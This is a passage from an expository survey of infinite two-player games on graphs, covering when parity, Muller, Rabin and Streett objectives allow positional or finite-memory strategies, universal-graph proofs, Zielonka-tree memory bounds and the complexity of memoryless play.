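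The first step is to prove that any infinite sequence of good words, joined end to end, succeeds. For good words u₀, u₁, u₂, …, we build an arena with one hub and a round trip from the hub for each word, and let the opponent control every move. A positional strategy repeats one good word forever, so the opponent cannot win positionally. Since the objective is bipositional, the opponent cannot win at all, so every run in the arena succeeds, including u₀u₁u₂…. The same argument with the players exchanged shows that any infinite sequence of bad words fails. This excludes average reward. With the objective "average at least 0", each of the one-letter words −1, −1/2, −1/3, … is bad, yet joined together they succeed.

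Next we compare good words by which bad words they outweigh, where a good word u outweighs a bad word v if uv is good. Suppose that u outweighs v but not v′, while u′ outweighs v′ but not v. Then vu and v′u′ are good, so vuv′u′ is good. Moving v to the end gives uv′u′v, which must also be good. But uv′ and u′v are both bad, so uv′u′v is bad, a contradiction. So, of any two good words, one outweighs every bad word that the other outweighs. The good words therefore fall into levels of increasing strength.

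There are only finitely many levels. If there were an infinite rising sequence u₀, u₁, u₂, …, we could pick for each n a bad word vₙ that uₙ₊₁ outweighs and uₙ does not. The run u₀v₀u₁v₁u₂v₂… would then fail, because it can be grouped as (u₀v₀)(u₁v₁)…, which consists of bad words. But it would also succeed, because grouping it as u₀(v₀u₁)(v₁u₂)… gives only good words after a finite beginning. This is a contradiction, and an infinite falling sequence leads to the same one.

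The levels of good words get the numbers 2, 4, 6, … from the weakest up, and each bad word gets the odd number just below that of the weakest level that outweighs it. Bad words that no good word outweighs get the highest number of all. Since every colour is a one-letter word, this numbering gives every colour a priority.

It remains to show that one strong word outweighs any number of weaker ones in a row. Let u be good, and let L be the set of words x for which ux is good. Regrouping a run as before gives a number k such that k copies of u, followed by any sequence of words from L, form a good word. Let k be the smallest such number. If k is greater than 1, then for some sequence v of words from L, k − 1 copies of u followed by v form a bad word, and so does v followed by k − 1 copies of u. Joining the second bad word to the front of the first and moving the first v to the end gives 2k −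 2 copies of u followed by vv, which is bad. But 2k − 2 is at least k, and vv is also a sequence of words from L, so this word must also be good, a contradiction. Hence k is 1. The same holds for bad words.

Finally, let p be the highest priority that occurs infinitely often in a run. After a finite beginning, we cut the run just before each colour of priority p. Every piece starts with such a colour and continues with colours of priority at most p, so all the pieces are good if p is even and bad if p is odd. By the first step, the run succeeds exactly when p is even.

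Each arena in this proof belongs to one player and has only one vertex with a choice. So the lift from one player to two also holds on infinite arenas for prefix-independent objectives. Berthon and Le Roux credit this result to Kopczyński's 2008 thesis.

### Objectives that depend on the beginning

Safety and reachability are also bipositional on infinite arenas. Neither is prefix-independent, so the bipositional objectives include more than parity. Casares and Ohlmann extend the characterisation to objectives that are not prefix-independent.

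The residual of an objective after a finite beginning is the set of continuations that lead to success. One requirement for a bipositional objective is that its residuals form a chain, each containing the next. Otherwise, two residuals would each contain a continuation that the other lacks. The agent could then reach the same vertex after either beginning, have to choose between those two continuations, and need to remember which beginning occurred. The objective "the run starts with ab" doesn't meet this requirement, because the agent needs ab next at the start but b next after an a.

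The chain must also be finite, which excludes some thresholds on discounted sums. Take the objective "the discounted sum is at least 0" with arbitrary real rewards. Suppose that for every k there is a starting vertex whose only edge has reward 1/k and leads to w. At w the agent chooses a number n, receives −1/n, and then gets 0 forever. The total is 1/k − γ/n, so the agent can win from the kth starting vertex by choosing n = k. But no single n works from every starting vertex, because 1/k is less than γ/n when k is large enough. In general, an infinite chain of residuals contains a sequence that keeps shrinking or one that keeps growing. The agent has this difficulty in the first case, and the opponent has it in the second.

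However, a finite chain of residuals is not sufficient. The objective "two a's occur in a row at some point" has three residuals (at the start, after a single a, and after success), each containing the one before. Suppose the agent controls a vertex with a round trip that gives ba and an exit that gives abbb…. It wins by making one round trip and then leaving, which gives baabbb…. Both positional strategies lose, because leaving at once gives abbb… and staying forever gives baba….

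### Colours on edges or on vertices

So far the colours have been on the edges. Putting them on the vertices instead makes more objectives bipositional. Berthon and Le Roux illustrate this with the objective "eventually alternate a and b", which a run meets if it ends in ababab…. On a single vertex with an a-loop and a b-loop, the agent has to remember which loop it took last. This arena can't occur with colours on the vertices, because each vertex has a single colour, so the agent can see the last colour from where the token is. On an arena with one a-vertex and one b-vertex, each with an edge to itself and an edge to the other, the agent meets the objective by always moving to the other vertex.

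The objective is bipositional on every vertex-coloured arena. We can give each edge priority 0 if its two ends have different colours and 1 if they have the same colour. The highest priority that occurs infinitely often is then even exactly when the run eventually alternates between a and b. This gives an edge-coloured parity game with the same vertices and moves, so both players have positional strategies, which they can use unchanged in the original game.

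Berthon and Le Roux prove that, with finitely many colours, a prefix-independent objective is bipositional on all vertex-coloured arenas if and only if it is a parity objective on ordered pairs of consecutive colours. As with edge-coloured arenas, it is enough to check arenas where one player owns every vertex and only one vertex offers a choice.

Their proof first ranks whole words by repeating the argument about good and bad words for each colour a, using words that start with a and a hub of colour a. They then show that swapping pieces of a run that start with the same colour doesn't affect whether the run succeeds. With finitely many colours, success therefore depends only on which ordered pairs occur infinitely often, and they use this to assign a priority to each pair. The proof also shows that such an objective over n colours is determined by which words of length at most 2n succeed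 when repeated for ever.

The vertex-coloured class also includes "see both a and b infinitely often" when a and b are the only colours. The pairs ab and ba get priority 2, and aa and bb get priority 1. Adding a third colour c removes the objective from the class. Suppose the agent owns a c-vertex from which it can visit an a-vertex or a b-vertex, each leading straight back. It has to keep switching between the two, but it can't tell from the colour of its current vertex which one it visited last.

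The two settings agree for parity because inserting its lowest priority, 0, doesn't change who wins. This let us give the original vertices priority 0 in the earlier conversion from edge colours to vertex colours. "Eventually alternate a and b" has no such colour. This objective isn't selective either, so Gimbert and Zielonka's theorem also depends on colours being on the edges. Berthon and Le Roux leave open whether a version with pairs of colours holds for general preferences on finite vertex-coloured arenas.

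### Infinitely many priorities

It makes no difference whether the highest or the lowest recurring priority decides when there are finitely many priorities, since we can renumber them in the opposite order, but the two rules differ when every natural number is a priority. *Positional Determinacy of Games with Infinitely Many Priorities* (Grädel and Walukiewicz, 2006) studies both rules on vertex-coloured arenas. Under either rule, the agent succeeds if the deciding priority is even or doesn't exist.

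If the highest recurring priority decides the winner, even finite memory may not be enough. In one example, the agent owns a vertex of priority 0 and can move from it to a vertex of any odd priority, each of which leads straight back. The agent wins by visiting 1, 3, 5 and so on, because only priority 0 then recurs. A strategy with finite memory uses only finitely many different moves from the vertex, so some odd priority recurs and the agent loses. Finite memory can also fail on arenas without an opponent where no vertex has more than two exits.

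If the lowest priority that recurs infinitely often decides the winner, both players have positional winning strategies on all vertex-coloured arenas, finite or infinite. Part of the reason is that when the token returns to a vertex infinitely often, that vertex's priority m recurs, so only the finitely many priorities below m can still change the result. On edge-coloured arenas, returning to a vertex does not give this bound. If a single vertex has loops of priority 1, 3, 5, and so on, the agent wins by taking each loop once, since then no priority recurs, but a positional strategy takes the same loop forever and loses. This agrees with Colcombet and Niwiński's theorem, which allows only finitely many priorities.

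Grädel and Walukiewicz also prove a converse for objectives that depend only on which colours occur infinitely often. If there are infinitely many colours and such an objective is bipositional on all vertex-coloured arenas, it reduces to a parity objective in which the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often determines the winner, possibly after the players swap roles.

This rule shows that Berthon and Le Roux's theorem fails when there are infinitely many colours. Suppose we could express the rule as parity on pairs with q priorities. For each k from 0 to q, take a run that sweeps up and down between k and q for ever, staying at q for two steps each time. The lowest recurring colour is k, so success and failure alternate as k rises. The set of recurring pairs shrinks as k rises, so the highest priority of a recurring pair can't rise. But that priority has to switch between even and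 odd each time k increases by one, so it must fall each time. This takes q + 1 different priorities, but we have only q. Berthon and Le Roux can still rank whole words when there are infinitely many colours, but they leave open which simpler description could replace parity on pairs.

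## How is an objective proved positional, and which combinations stay so?

A proof that an objective is positional must cover every arena, finite or infinite. Ohlmann (2023), in *Characterizing Positionality in Games of Infinite Duration over Infinite Graphs*, showed that constructing one kind of ordered graph for the objective is enough. These graphs also help show which combinations of positional objectives remain positional.

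### Folding a strategy into a table

Suppose the agent has a winning strategy that uses memory. We can draw it as a graph without players, with a separate copy of each vertex for every history that leads to it. A copy of an agent's vertex keeps only the edge that the strategy takes after that history, and a copy of an opponent's vertex keeps all its edges. The strategy wins exactly when every infinite path in this graph meets the objective, in which case we say that the graph satisfies the objective.

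Different copies of an agent's vertex may have different outgoing edges, and a positional strategy has to settle on one of them. For a prefix-independent objective, Ohlmann's method makes this choice with the help of a graph U that has three properties:

- U is universal. It satisfies the objective, and every other graph that satisfies the objective has a map into U that takes each edge to an edge of the same colour.
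- U is monotone. Its vertices are in a linear order, and if an edge of colour c leads from u to u′, then an edge of colour c also leads from every vertex at or above u to every vertex at or below u′.
- U is well-ordered. Every non-empty set of its vertices has a lowest element, so no sequence of vertices can descend for ever.

(Infinite graphs can be arbitrarily large, so the method uses one such U for each bound on their size.)

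To find a positional strategy, we put the graphs of winning strategies for all vertices in the winning region side by side and map them into U. Let m(v) be the lowest image of any copy of v. At v, the agent makes the move chosen at a copy with this image. If the move follows an edge of colour c to v′, then U has an edge of colour c from m(v) to the image of some copy of v′. That image is at or above m(v′), so by monotonicity U also has an edge of colour c from m(v) to m(v′). The same holds for the opponent's moves, because copies of its vertices keep all their edges. Every run v₀v₁v₂… therefore has the same colours as the path m(v₀)m(v₁)m(v₂)… in U, and every path in U meets the objective.

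No such U exists for "see both a and b infinitely often". On the two loops, the alternating strategy has the graph s →a t →b s. By monotonicity, U has an a-loop at the image of s if that image is at or below the image of t, and a b-loop at the image of t otherwise. Repeating either loop forever gives a path that fails the objective because it sees only one of a and b.

### Ranks for Büchi and parity

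In a Büchi game, each edge has the colour "good" or "wait". The vertices of U are ranks 0, 1, 2, …. Good edges lead from every rank to every rank, and wait edges lead only to lower ranks, so no path can take wait edges forever. In a finite graph that satisfies the objective, the rank of a vertex is the largest number of wait edges a path can take before the next good edge. In an infinite graph, there may be no largest number, for example when the opponent can choose any n and then make the agent wait n steps. Ohlmann therefore uses ordinals, which continue the natural numbers past infinity and still allow no infinite descent.

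For parity, each vertex of U has one rank for every odd priority. We list the ranks from the largest odd priority to the smallest and compare lists in dictionary order. An edge of priority p constrains only the ranks for odd priorities of at least p. That part of the list must fall if p is odd and must not rise if p is even. With priorities 1, 2 and 3, the list is a pair (x₃, x₁):

| Priority of the edge | What must happen to the ranks |
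|---|---|
| 1 | (x₃, x₁) falls in dictionary order |
| 2 | x₃ does not rise, and x₁ can take any value |
| 3 | x₃ falls, and x₁ can take any value |

Every path in U meets the parity objective. If priority 3 occurred infinitely often, x₃ would fall infinitely often without ever rising, and if only priority 1 occurred from some point on, the pair would fall forever.

For example, suppose a patrol robot at a junction can set off an alarm (priority 3) and stay where it is, go straight to the dock (one step of priority 1), or take a detour there (two steps of priority 1). Docking has priority 2 and brings it back to the junction. A wasteful strategy sets off the alarm on the first visit and then alternates between the detour and the direct way. The copies of the junction get these ranks:

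| Visit | Move | (x₃, x₁) |
|---|---|---|
| first | alarm | (1, 0) |
| second, fourth, … | detour | (0, 2) |
| third, fifth, … | direct | (0, 1) |

The lowest pair is (0, 1), so the positional strategy always takes the direct way. Emerson and Jutla used the same ranks in 1991 to prove that parity is positional on all arenas.

### Repairing the long-run average

The objective "the long-run average is at least 0" isn't positional on infinite arenas, because an agent may have to make longer and longer trips, each with a total reward of −1. *Positionality in $\Sigma^0_2$ and a Completeness Result* (Ohlmann and Skrzypczak, 2023) uses ordered structures of this kind to prove that "the long-run average is greater than 0" is positional on all arenas when rewards are whole numbers.

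The version with "at least 0" has a substitute, which requires the running total of the rewards to stay above some bound. On finite arenas, the agent can win with the substitute exactly when it can win with the original, and the substitute is positional on all arenas. In the example with longer and longer trips, the total falls without limit, so the agent can't win with the substitute at all. Ohlmann and Skrzypczak prove that every prefix-independent objective that is positional on finite arenas has such a substitute, provided it has a colour that we can insert between other colours or delete without affecting success.

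### The converse and the neutral colour

Ohlmann's converse needs a slightly stronger condition. A colour is neutral if inserting or deleting it never affects success and if every run that eventually contains only this colour succeeds. In parity games, priority 0 is neutral. If a positional objective has a neutral colour, it has monotone, well-ordered universal graphs.

The proof takes any graph that satisfies the objective and lets the opponent choose the path through it. For every non-empty set A of vertices, it adds a vertex that belongs to the agent. When the token is on a member of A, the opponent may move it to this new vertex, and the agent must then move it to a member of A. Both moves have the neutral colour. The agent can win by returning the token to where it came from, which takes memory. Since the objective is positional, the agent can also win by fixing one member of each set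 A and always moving the token there.

We can therefore add a neutral edge from every member of A to the chosen one without creating a path that fails. The chosen member acts as the lowest element of A, so the neutral edges well-order the vertices once we merge those with neutral edges in both directions. To make the graph monotone, we add an edge of colour c from the start to the end of every path that has one c-edge and is neutral otherwise.

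The same game can show that an objective is not positional. For example, the colours are the natural numbers, and the objective is that only finitely many of them occur infinitely often. The opponent walks along an infinite path whose nth edge has colour n. At any time it may hand the token to the agent, who puts the token back anywhere on the path, and these moves have colour 0. If the agent returns the token to where it came from, only 0 can occur infinitely often. But if the agent always returns the token to the same place, as it must without memory, the opponent can walk further each time, so that infinitely many colours occur infinitely often.

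Nobody knows whether the converse holds without a neutral colour. This amounts to asking whether adding a neutral colour to a positional objective can destroy its positionality, and Ohlmann conjectures that it can't. Casares and Ohlmann prove the conjecture for omega-regular objectives and for objectives where either every success or every failure is certain after finitely many steps. The objective "some number occurs infinitely often", with all natural numbers as colours, was among the best candidates for a counterexample. Casares, Ohlmann and colleagues (2026) show in *Infinite Lexicographic Products of Positional Objectives* that it is positional both with and without a neutral colour.

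The conjecture is about colours on edges. Its counterpart for vertices is false, because "eventually alternate a and b" is positional on vertex-coloured arenas but not once we add a neutral colour. The agent can then no longer tell from its current vertex whether a or b came last, as also happens with "see both a and b infinitely often" when there is a third colour.

### Requiring both objectives, or either

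Meeting two positional objectives at once may require memory. "See a infinitely often" and "see b infinitely often" are both Büchi objectives and therefore positional, but their intersection, "see both a and b infinitely often", requires memory. The negation of a positional objective may also require memory. For example, "see a only finitely often or b only finitely often" is positional, but its negation is that same intersection.

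Unions are more promising. In 2006 Kopczyński conjectured that the union of two prefix-independent positional objectives is always positional. Without prefix-independence, the union can fail to be positional. For example, "never see a" and "never see b" are both positional, but suppose a vertex has an a-loop and a b-loop, and the token reaches it by an a-edge from one starting vertex and by a b-edge from another. To meet the union, the agent must repeat the colour it arrived with, and no single table does this for both starting vertices.

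Without an opponent, the conjecture is easy to prove. A run that meets the union meets one of the two objectives, so the agent can use a positional strategy for that one. An opponent makes the problem harder, because the agent may be able to guarantee the union without being able to guarantee either objective on its own.

Casares and Ohlmann prove the conjecture for omega-regular objectives, using automata to characterise which of these are positional. Their proof requires only one of the two objectives to be prefix-independent.

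The union theorem gives a short proof that Rabin objectives are positional. A Rabin objective is a list of pairs (G, B), and a run succeeds if, for at least one pair, it sees G infinitely often and B only finitely often. For example, a robot might have to deliver post for ever with only finitely many collisions, or patrol for ever with only finitely many alarms. Each pair alone is a parity objective, with priority 3 for B, 2 for G and 1 for everything else, so it is positional and prefix-independent. The theorem then implies that the union of the pairs, which is the Rabin objective, is positional too. The opponent may still need memory. For example, with the pairs (a, b) and (b, a), an opponent who controls the two loops has to keep alternating between them.

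Universal graphs give some results beyond the omega-regular case. For the union of two objectives, we can place a universal graph for one above a universal graph for the other, add all downward edges, and repeat this stack many times. A path can move down between copies only finitely often, so it eventually stays in one copy and meets that copy's objective. Ohlmann proves that the stack is universal for a class of objectives that includes co-Büchi, but it isn't universal for Büchi objectives. For example, a vertex with an a-loop and a b-loop satisfies "see a infinitely often or b infinitely often", but it can't map into the stack if no single copy allows both loops.

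Ohlmann and Skrzypczak prove the conjecture for countable unions of objectives that meet two conditions. Each objective must have a neutral colour, and it must itself be a countable union of objectives for which any failure is certain after finitely many steps. Co-Büchi meets the second condition because it is the union over all n of "no bad colour after step n".

### A counterexample on finite arenas

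*Energy Games over Totally Ordered Groups* (Kozachinskiy, 2022) refuted the conjecture for finite arenas. Its objectives involve strings of the letters a, A, b and B, in which the neighbouring pairs aA, Aa, bB and Bb cancel, so abBa shortens to aa. The shortened strings form a free group. They have a linear order in which adding the same string to the front or the end of two strings never changes which is larger.

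A run produces a sequence of shortened strings as it adds letters. One objective requires this sequence to contain an infinite decreasing subsequence, and the other requires an infinite increasing one. Kozachinskiy proves that such objectives are bipositional on finite arenas. In the proof, a word is negative if its shortened string is below the empty string. Joining two negative words gives a negative word, joining two non-negative words gives a non-negative one, and moving letters from the front of a word to its end doesn't change its sign.

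Any sequence with infinitely many different values contains an infinite increasing or decreasing subsequence. A run therefore meets the union exactly when its shortened string becomes arbitrarily long. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between left and right. The opponent adds a or A after a left move and b or B after a right move. If the agent always goes left, the opponent can alternate a and A, so the string never has more than one letter. Always going right fails in the same way. But if the agent alternates between left and right, neighbouring letters never cancel and the string grows with each move, so the agent wins with one bit of memory.

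This union is positional when the agent moves alone, so being positional with one player doesn't guarantee being positional with two when only the agent has to do without memory. Kopczyński's conjecture is still open over all arenas. The example doesn't settle it there because Kozachinskiy's objectives are in general not positional on infinite arenas.

### Putting objectives in order of priority

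A designer can also rank objectives. Suppose a robot has one objective for emergency calls and another for cleaning, each with its own colours. If calls keep coming for ever, only the emergency objective counts, and we judge it by the emergency colours alone. If the calls stop, the cleaning objective decides. This combination is called a lexicographic product and, unlike an intersection, it doesn't require both objectives to be met.

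Ohlmann proves that the lexicographic product of two prefix-independent positional objectives with neutral colours is positional. The vertices of the product's universal graph are pairs, one vertex from each objective's graph, ordered first by the vertex for the more important objective. An edge with a colour from the more important objective follows that objective's graph and can change the other vertex in any way. An edge with a colour from the less important objective either lowers the more important objective's vertex, or leaves it unchanged and follows the less important objective's graph. Parity is a product of trivial objectives, one for each priority, which are always met for even priorities and never met for odd ones. Applied to parity, the construction gives exactly the lists of ranks above.

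Casares and colleagues extend the result to infinite sequences of objectives, where either the highest or the lowest recurring index can take precedence. When the highest does, the definition has to count a run as a failure if its indices are unbounded. When the lowest does, it has to count a run as a failure if no index recurs.

This also changes the result for parity with infinitely many priorities. In Grädel and Walukiewicz's version, the agent succeeds if no priority occurs infinitely often, and on edge-coloured arenas it may need memory to do this. If such runs count as failures, the agent never needs memory under the lowest-priority rule. The same holds under the highest-priority rule if runs with unbounded priorities count as failures. The opponent may then need memory. For example, at a vertex with loops of priority 0, 2, 4, …, the opponent wins by taking each loop once but loses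 by repeating one loop forever.

### No class with "and", "or" and "not"

Designers often write specifications in a logic, where they can combine conditions freely. Newman and Plummer (2026), in *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic*, asked whether such a logic could be restricted to positional objectives. They considered classes of omega-regular objectives closed under Boolean operations, taking residuals, and recolourings that replace each colour by a fixed word. If every objective in such a class is positional, the only prefix-independent objectives it can contain are the two trivial ones, one that every run meets and one that no run meets.

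For Büchi objectives, this is because recolouring turns "see a infinitely often" into "see b infinitely often", so a class closed under intersection also contains "see both infinitely often". With a third colour, that objective needs memory on vertex-coloured arenas as well. Newman and Plummer also prove that linear temporal logic, a standard specification language, can express every omega-regular positional objective. But it allows all Boolean combinations, so it also expresses objectives that need memory.

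## If memory is needed, how much is enough?

The agent needs one bit of memory to "see both a and b infinitely often" on the two loops. One bit is also enough for this objective in every other arena. The construction that proves this also gives a finite bound on memory for every omega-regular objective.

### Building the memory into the arena

We run a deterministic automaton beside the arena. It reads each colour as the token moves and assigns the step a priority. The automaton for "see both a and b infinitely often" has two states. It stays in state A until it reads an a, and in state B until it reads a b.

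| State | Colour | Next state | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a | B | 1 |
| A | any other | A | 1 |
| B | b | A | 2 |
| B | any other | B | 1 |

Going from A to B takes an a and going back takes a b, so priority 2 recurs exactly when both colours do.

The product arena has a vertex (v, q) for every vertex v of the original arena and every automaton state q, and the owner of v also owns (v, q). If an edge of colour c leads from v to v′, and the automaton moves from q to q′ when it reads c, then the product has an edge from (v, q) to (v′, q′) with the automaton's priority for that step. Because the automaton is deterministic, each run in the original arena matches exactly one run in the product that begins in the automaton's starting state. The original run meets the objective exactly when the matching product run meets the parity objective.

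Parity is positional, so if the agent can win, it can win the product game with one fixed edge for each pair (v, q). In the original arena, this is a finite-memory strategy whose memory states are the states of the automaton. In the two-loop arena, the strategy takes a at (v, A) and b at (v, B), which gives abab….

The argument also works for the opponent and on infinite arenas. Every omega-regular objective has a deterministic parity automaton, so neither player needs more memory states than that automaton has. (Reward machines use the same product in reinforcement learning, and random choice can sometimes replace the memory.)

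If each of k colours must appear infinitely often, k memory states are enough, because the automaton can use one state to wait for each colour in turn. All k are needed on a single vertex with k loops, one for each colour, because a strategy with fewer memory states cannot use every loop.

The automaton may have more states than the agent needs. In a Rabin game the agent needs no memory, but the opponent may need some, and the automaton's states must provide it.

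### The latest appearance record

A Streett objective is the negation of a Rabin objective. It consists of pairs of colours, each with a request and a response, and a run succeeds if, whenever a request occurs infinitely often, its response does too. A Muller objective lists sets of colours, and a run succeeds if the set of colours that occur infinitely often is on the list. Büchi, parity, Rabin and Streett objectives over finitely many colours are all Muller objectives.

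The latest appearance record of Gurevich and Harrington is a kind of memory that works for every Muller objective. It lists all the colours, most recent first. When a colour occurs, we note its position p and move it to the front. If the list is abc and c occurs, p is 3 and the list becomes cab. The step gets priority 2p if the first p colours form a successful set, and 2p − 1 if they don't.

Suppose r colours recur. They eventually fill the first r positions, and from then on p never exceeds r. The colour in position r stays there until it occurs again, so p equals r infinitely often, and each time the first r colours are the ones that recur. The highest recurring priority is therefore even exactly when the run succeeds.

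With n colours there are n! possible lists, which is 6 for three colours and 3,628,800 for ten. *How Much Memory is Needed to Win Infinite Games?* (Dziembowski, Jurdziński and Walukiewicz, 1997) shows that this factorial growth is sometimes unavoidable, even in an arena with only 2n vertices. In the paper's example, the opponent repeatedly names one of n letters and the agent replies with a number from 1 to n. The agent wins if the largest number it uses infinitely often equals the number of letters the opponent names infinitely often. It can win by keeping a list of the letters, most recently named first. Each time the opponent names a letter, the agent replies with that letter's position in the list and then moves it to the front.

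Any winning strategy in this game needs at least n! memory states, which can be proved by induction on n. If the opponent never names the letter x, the agent is playing the game with n − 1 letters. By induction, the opponent can then force the agent's memory through a loop of at least (n − 1)! states while naming every letter except x. If the agent replied n on this loop, the opponent could win by repeating it, so the agent never does. If the loops for two letters x and y shared a state, the opponent could alternate between them and name all n letters without the agent ever replying n, so the agent would lose. The n loops are therefore disjoint and contain at least n · (n − 1)! = n! states. For three letters, there are three loops of at least two states each.

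### The exact amount for each Muller objective

For many Muller objectives the agent needs far less than the full list. Dziembowski and colleagues compute the exact amount from a diagram called the Zielonka tree. The set of all colours goes at the top. Below each successful set we write its largest failing subsets, and below each failing set its largest successful subsets, ignoring the empty set. We number the tree from the bottom up. A set with nothing below it gets 1, a successful set gets the sum of the numbers directly below it, and a failing set gets the largest of them.

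*On the size of good-for-games Rabin automata* (2022) gives an example with three colours, whose successful sets are {a, b}, {a, c} and {b}. The full set {a, b, c} fails and has {a, b} and {a, c} below it. {a, b} has only {a} below it, so it gets 1. {a, c} has {a} and {c} below it, so it gets 2. The full set gets the larger of these numbers, so two memory states are enough, compared with six for the latest appearance record.

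The numbers are added at a successful set because the agent has to stop the run from settling in any of the failing subsets below it. The agent deals with these subsets in turn and has to remember which one it is on. At a failing set, the agent must confine the run to one of the successful subsets. The vertices where it can do so fall into separate regions, one for each subset, so the current vertex shows which subset to aim for and the regions can share memory states.

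Dziembowski and colleagues prove that this number of memory states is enough in every arena, and that each Muller objective has an arena where no smaller number is enough. According to *Random Fruits on the Zielonka Tree* (2009), the same number is enough for deterministic strategies that win almost surely when some moves are random.

The tree also explains the difference between Rabin and Streett objectives. For a Rabin objective, the union of two failing sets also fails, so a successful set has at most one set directly below it in the tree, and the number at the top is 1. For a Streett objective with k pairs that share no colours, the largest failing sets each lack one response, so there are k of them. The largest successful subset of each also lacks the matching request, which leaves k − 1 complete pairs. Repeating this gives k · (k − 1) · … · 1 = k! memory states.

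| k | k Büchi objectives at once | Streett, k separate pairs | Latest appearance record for the 2k Streett colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 24 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 720 |
| 5 | 5 | 120 | 3,628,800 |
| 10 | 10 | 3,628,800 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

### Reading colours or reading edges

These exact numbers apply to memory that can react to the particular edges the token takes. Memory that reads only colours may need more states. Kopczyński conjectured that both kinds always need the same number of states, as *Playing Safe, Ten Years Later* (2022) recounts, but Casares refuted this in *On the Minimisation of Transition-Based Rabin Automata* (2021).

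The objective "exactly two of the n colours occur infinitely often", with n at least 3, shows the gap between memory that reads edges and memory that reads only colours. Its tree gives 2 states, because each pair of colours has two single colours below it. But a memory that reads only colours needs at least n states. If it reads the same colour repeatedly, it eventually cycles through some of its states. With fewer than n states, the cycles for some two colours x and y share a state q, so some number of x's returns the memory from q to q, and so does some number of y's. Suppose the agent first reaches a vertex with its memory in q, and can choose there between two round trips, one producing that number of x's and the other that number of y's. The memory is in q at every return, so the agent always makes the same trip and sees only one colour infinitely often. A memory that reads edges needs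 only to record which trip came last, so that the agent can alternate between them.

Colour-only memory is also harder to minimise. *Characterising memory in infinite games* (2022) reports that deciding whether a colour-only memory with k states is enough for a Muller objective is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all inputs.

### One memory for every arena

Colour-only memory is useful because we can define it without knowing the arena. *Games Where You Can Play Optimally with Arena-Independent Finite Memory* characterises the preferences for which one such memory M lets both players play optimally on all finite arenas. The conditions are weaker versions of Gimbert and Zielonka's monotony and selectivity. For monotony, we compare only pasts that lead M to the same state, and for selectivity, we mix only round trips that bring M back to the state where they began. If M has a single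 state, the result is Gimbert and Zielonka's theorem.

"See both a and b infinitely often" is selective when M is the two-state automaton above, though not in the original sense. The word a is no longer a round trip from state A, since it leads to B. A round trip from A either contains no a, or goes through B and contains both colours. The failing round trips from A therefore all lack a, so any mixture of them also lacks a and fails. The same is true at B with b in place of a.

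Like the original theorem, the generalisation extends results from one-player games to two-player games. If a memory with n₁ states is enough for the agent on every finite arena where it moves alone, and a memory with n₂ states is enough for the opponent on every finite arena where the opponent moves alone, then running both side by side gives a memory with n₁ · n₂ states that is enough for both players in every two-player game. Applying the original theorem to product arenas wouldn't prove the generalisation, because that theorem needs its assumptions to hold on all arenas, not just product arenas.

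Bouyer, Randour and Vandenhove proved in *Characterizing Omega-Regularity through Finite-Memory Determinacy of Games on Infinite Graphs* (2021) that a finite colour-only memory is enough for both players in arenas of any size exactly when the objective is omega-regular. The product construction shows that such a memory is enough for every omega-regular objective. For the converse, they turn the memory into a parity automaton for the objective, whose states are pairs of a memory state and a residual. Colcombet and Niwiński's theorem is the special case of a prefix-independent objective that needs only one memory state. Such an objective has only one residual, so the automaton has a single state and gives each colour a fixed priority.

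On infinite arenas it makes no difference whether we ask for one memory that works everywhere or allow a different finite memory for each arena. If every colour-only memory failed in some arena, we could put those arenas side by side to form a single arena where every such memory fails. This argument doesn't work for finite arenas, because combining infinitely many of them gives an infinite arena.

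### When no finite memory is enough

*Games Where You Can Play Optimally with Arena-Independent Finite Memory* gives a game in which the agent has to count without limit. Colours are integers, and the agent wins if their running total either tends to infinity or equals zero infinitely often. The arena has two vertices, connected by edges of 0 in both directions. The agent owns one vertex, which has a loop of −1, and the opponent owns the other, which has a loop of +1.

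The agent wins by looping until the total is back to zero and then handing over the token. If the opponent keeps returning the token, the total is zero infinitely often, and if the opponent loops forever, the total tends to infinity.

Suppose instead that the agent has k memory states. It can loop at most k − 1 times in a row before leaving, because after k loops it has repeated a memory state and will never leave. The opponent therefore raises the total to k each time before returning the token, and the total is still at least 1 when the agent hands the token back. The total stays between 1 and k, so the agent loses. If the agent never leaves its vertex, the total falls forever and the agent also loses.

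On any finite arena where only one player has choices, that player can play optimally with finite memory, but how much it needs depends on the arena. This result does not extend to two players here, because an opponent can make the total arbitrarily large, while an agent alone only has to track totals up to some bound.

For some objectives, such as keeping several running totals from falling below a bound, finite memory is enough in each finite arena, but the amount needed grows with the arena and can be exponential.

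### Forbidding memory

*Positional-Player Games* (Kupferman and Shenwald, 2025) restricts one or both players to positional (memoryless) strategies, even where memory would help. Engineers impose this restriction when they repair a program by setting some of its decisions without adding state. A positional opponent can represent an unknown environment that always reacts the same way in a given state.

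One of their examples is a game in which the agent and the opponent take turns choosing "up" or "down", and the agent wins if both directions occur infinitely often. With memory, the agent wins by always choosing the opposite of the opponent's last move. If only the agent must do without memory, the opponent wins by copying the agent's last move. If both must do without memory, each can only repeat one direction, and the agent wins only if the two directions differ. Neither player has a winning strategy, because each direction a player can choose loses to one of the other player's choices.

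For prefix-independent objectives, the game stays determined if only one player is restricted. The free player guesses which table the other is using and plays a strategy that beats it. If a move contradicts the guess, the free player switches to the next table that fits the moves so far. A finite arena has only finitely many tables, so the guesses eventually stop changing, and earlier moves don't affect the result. For an objective such as "reach all of these places", those early moves may matter, and the game can be undetermined.

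Restricting both players to memoryless strategies is worse for determinacy. Kupferman and Shenwald prove that for every prefix-independent objective for which at least one player needs memory, but only a finite amount, there is an arena where neither player has a winning strategy under this restriction.

They also classify how hard it is to decide whether the agent wins. In the table below, P means an algorithm can decide this in polynomial time. NP means a proposed solution can be checked quickly, and co-NP means a proposed refutation can be. Σ₂ᵖ covers questions of the form "is there a table that beats every opposing table?", and PSPACE covers problems an algorithm can decide with a polynomial amount of storage. Every entry except P means the problem is among the hardest in its class.

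| Agent's objective | No restriction | Agent memoryless | Opponent memoryless | Both memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of several Büchi objectives | P | NP | P | NP |
| At least one of several co-Büchi objectives | P | P | co-NP | Σ₂ᵖ |
| Rabin | NP | NP | co-NP | Σ₂ᵖ |
| Streett | co-NP | NP | co-NP | NP |
| Muller | PSPACE | NP | co-NP | Σ₂ᵖ |

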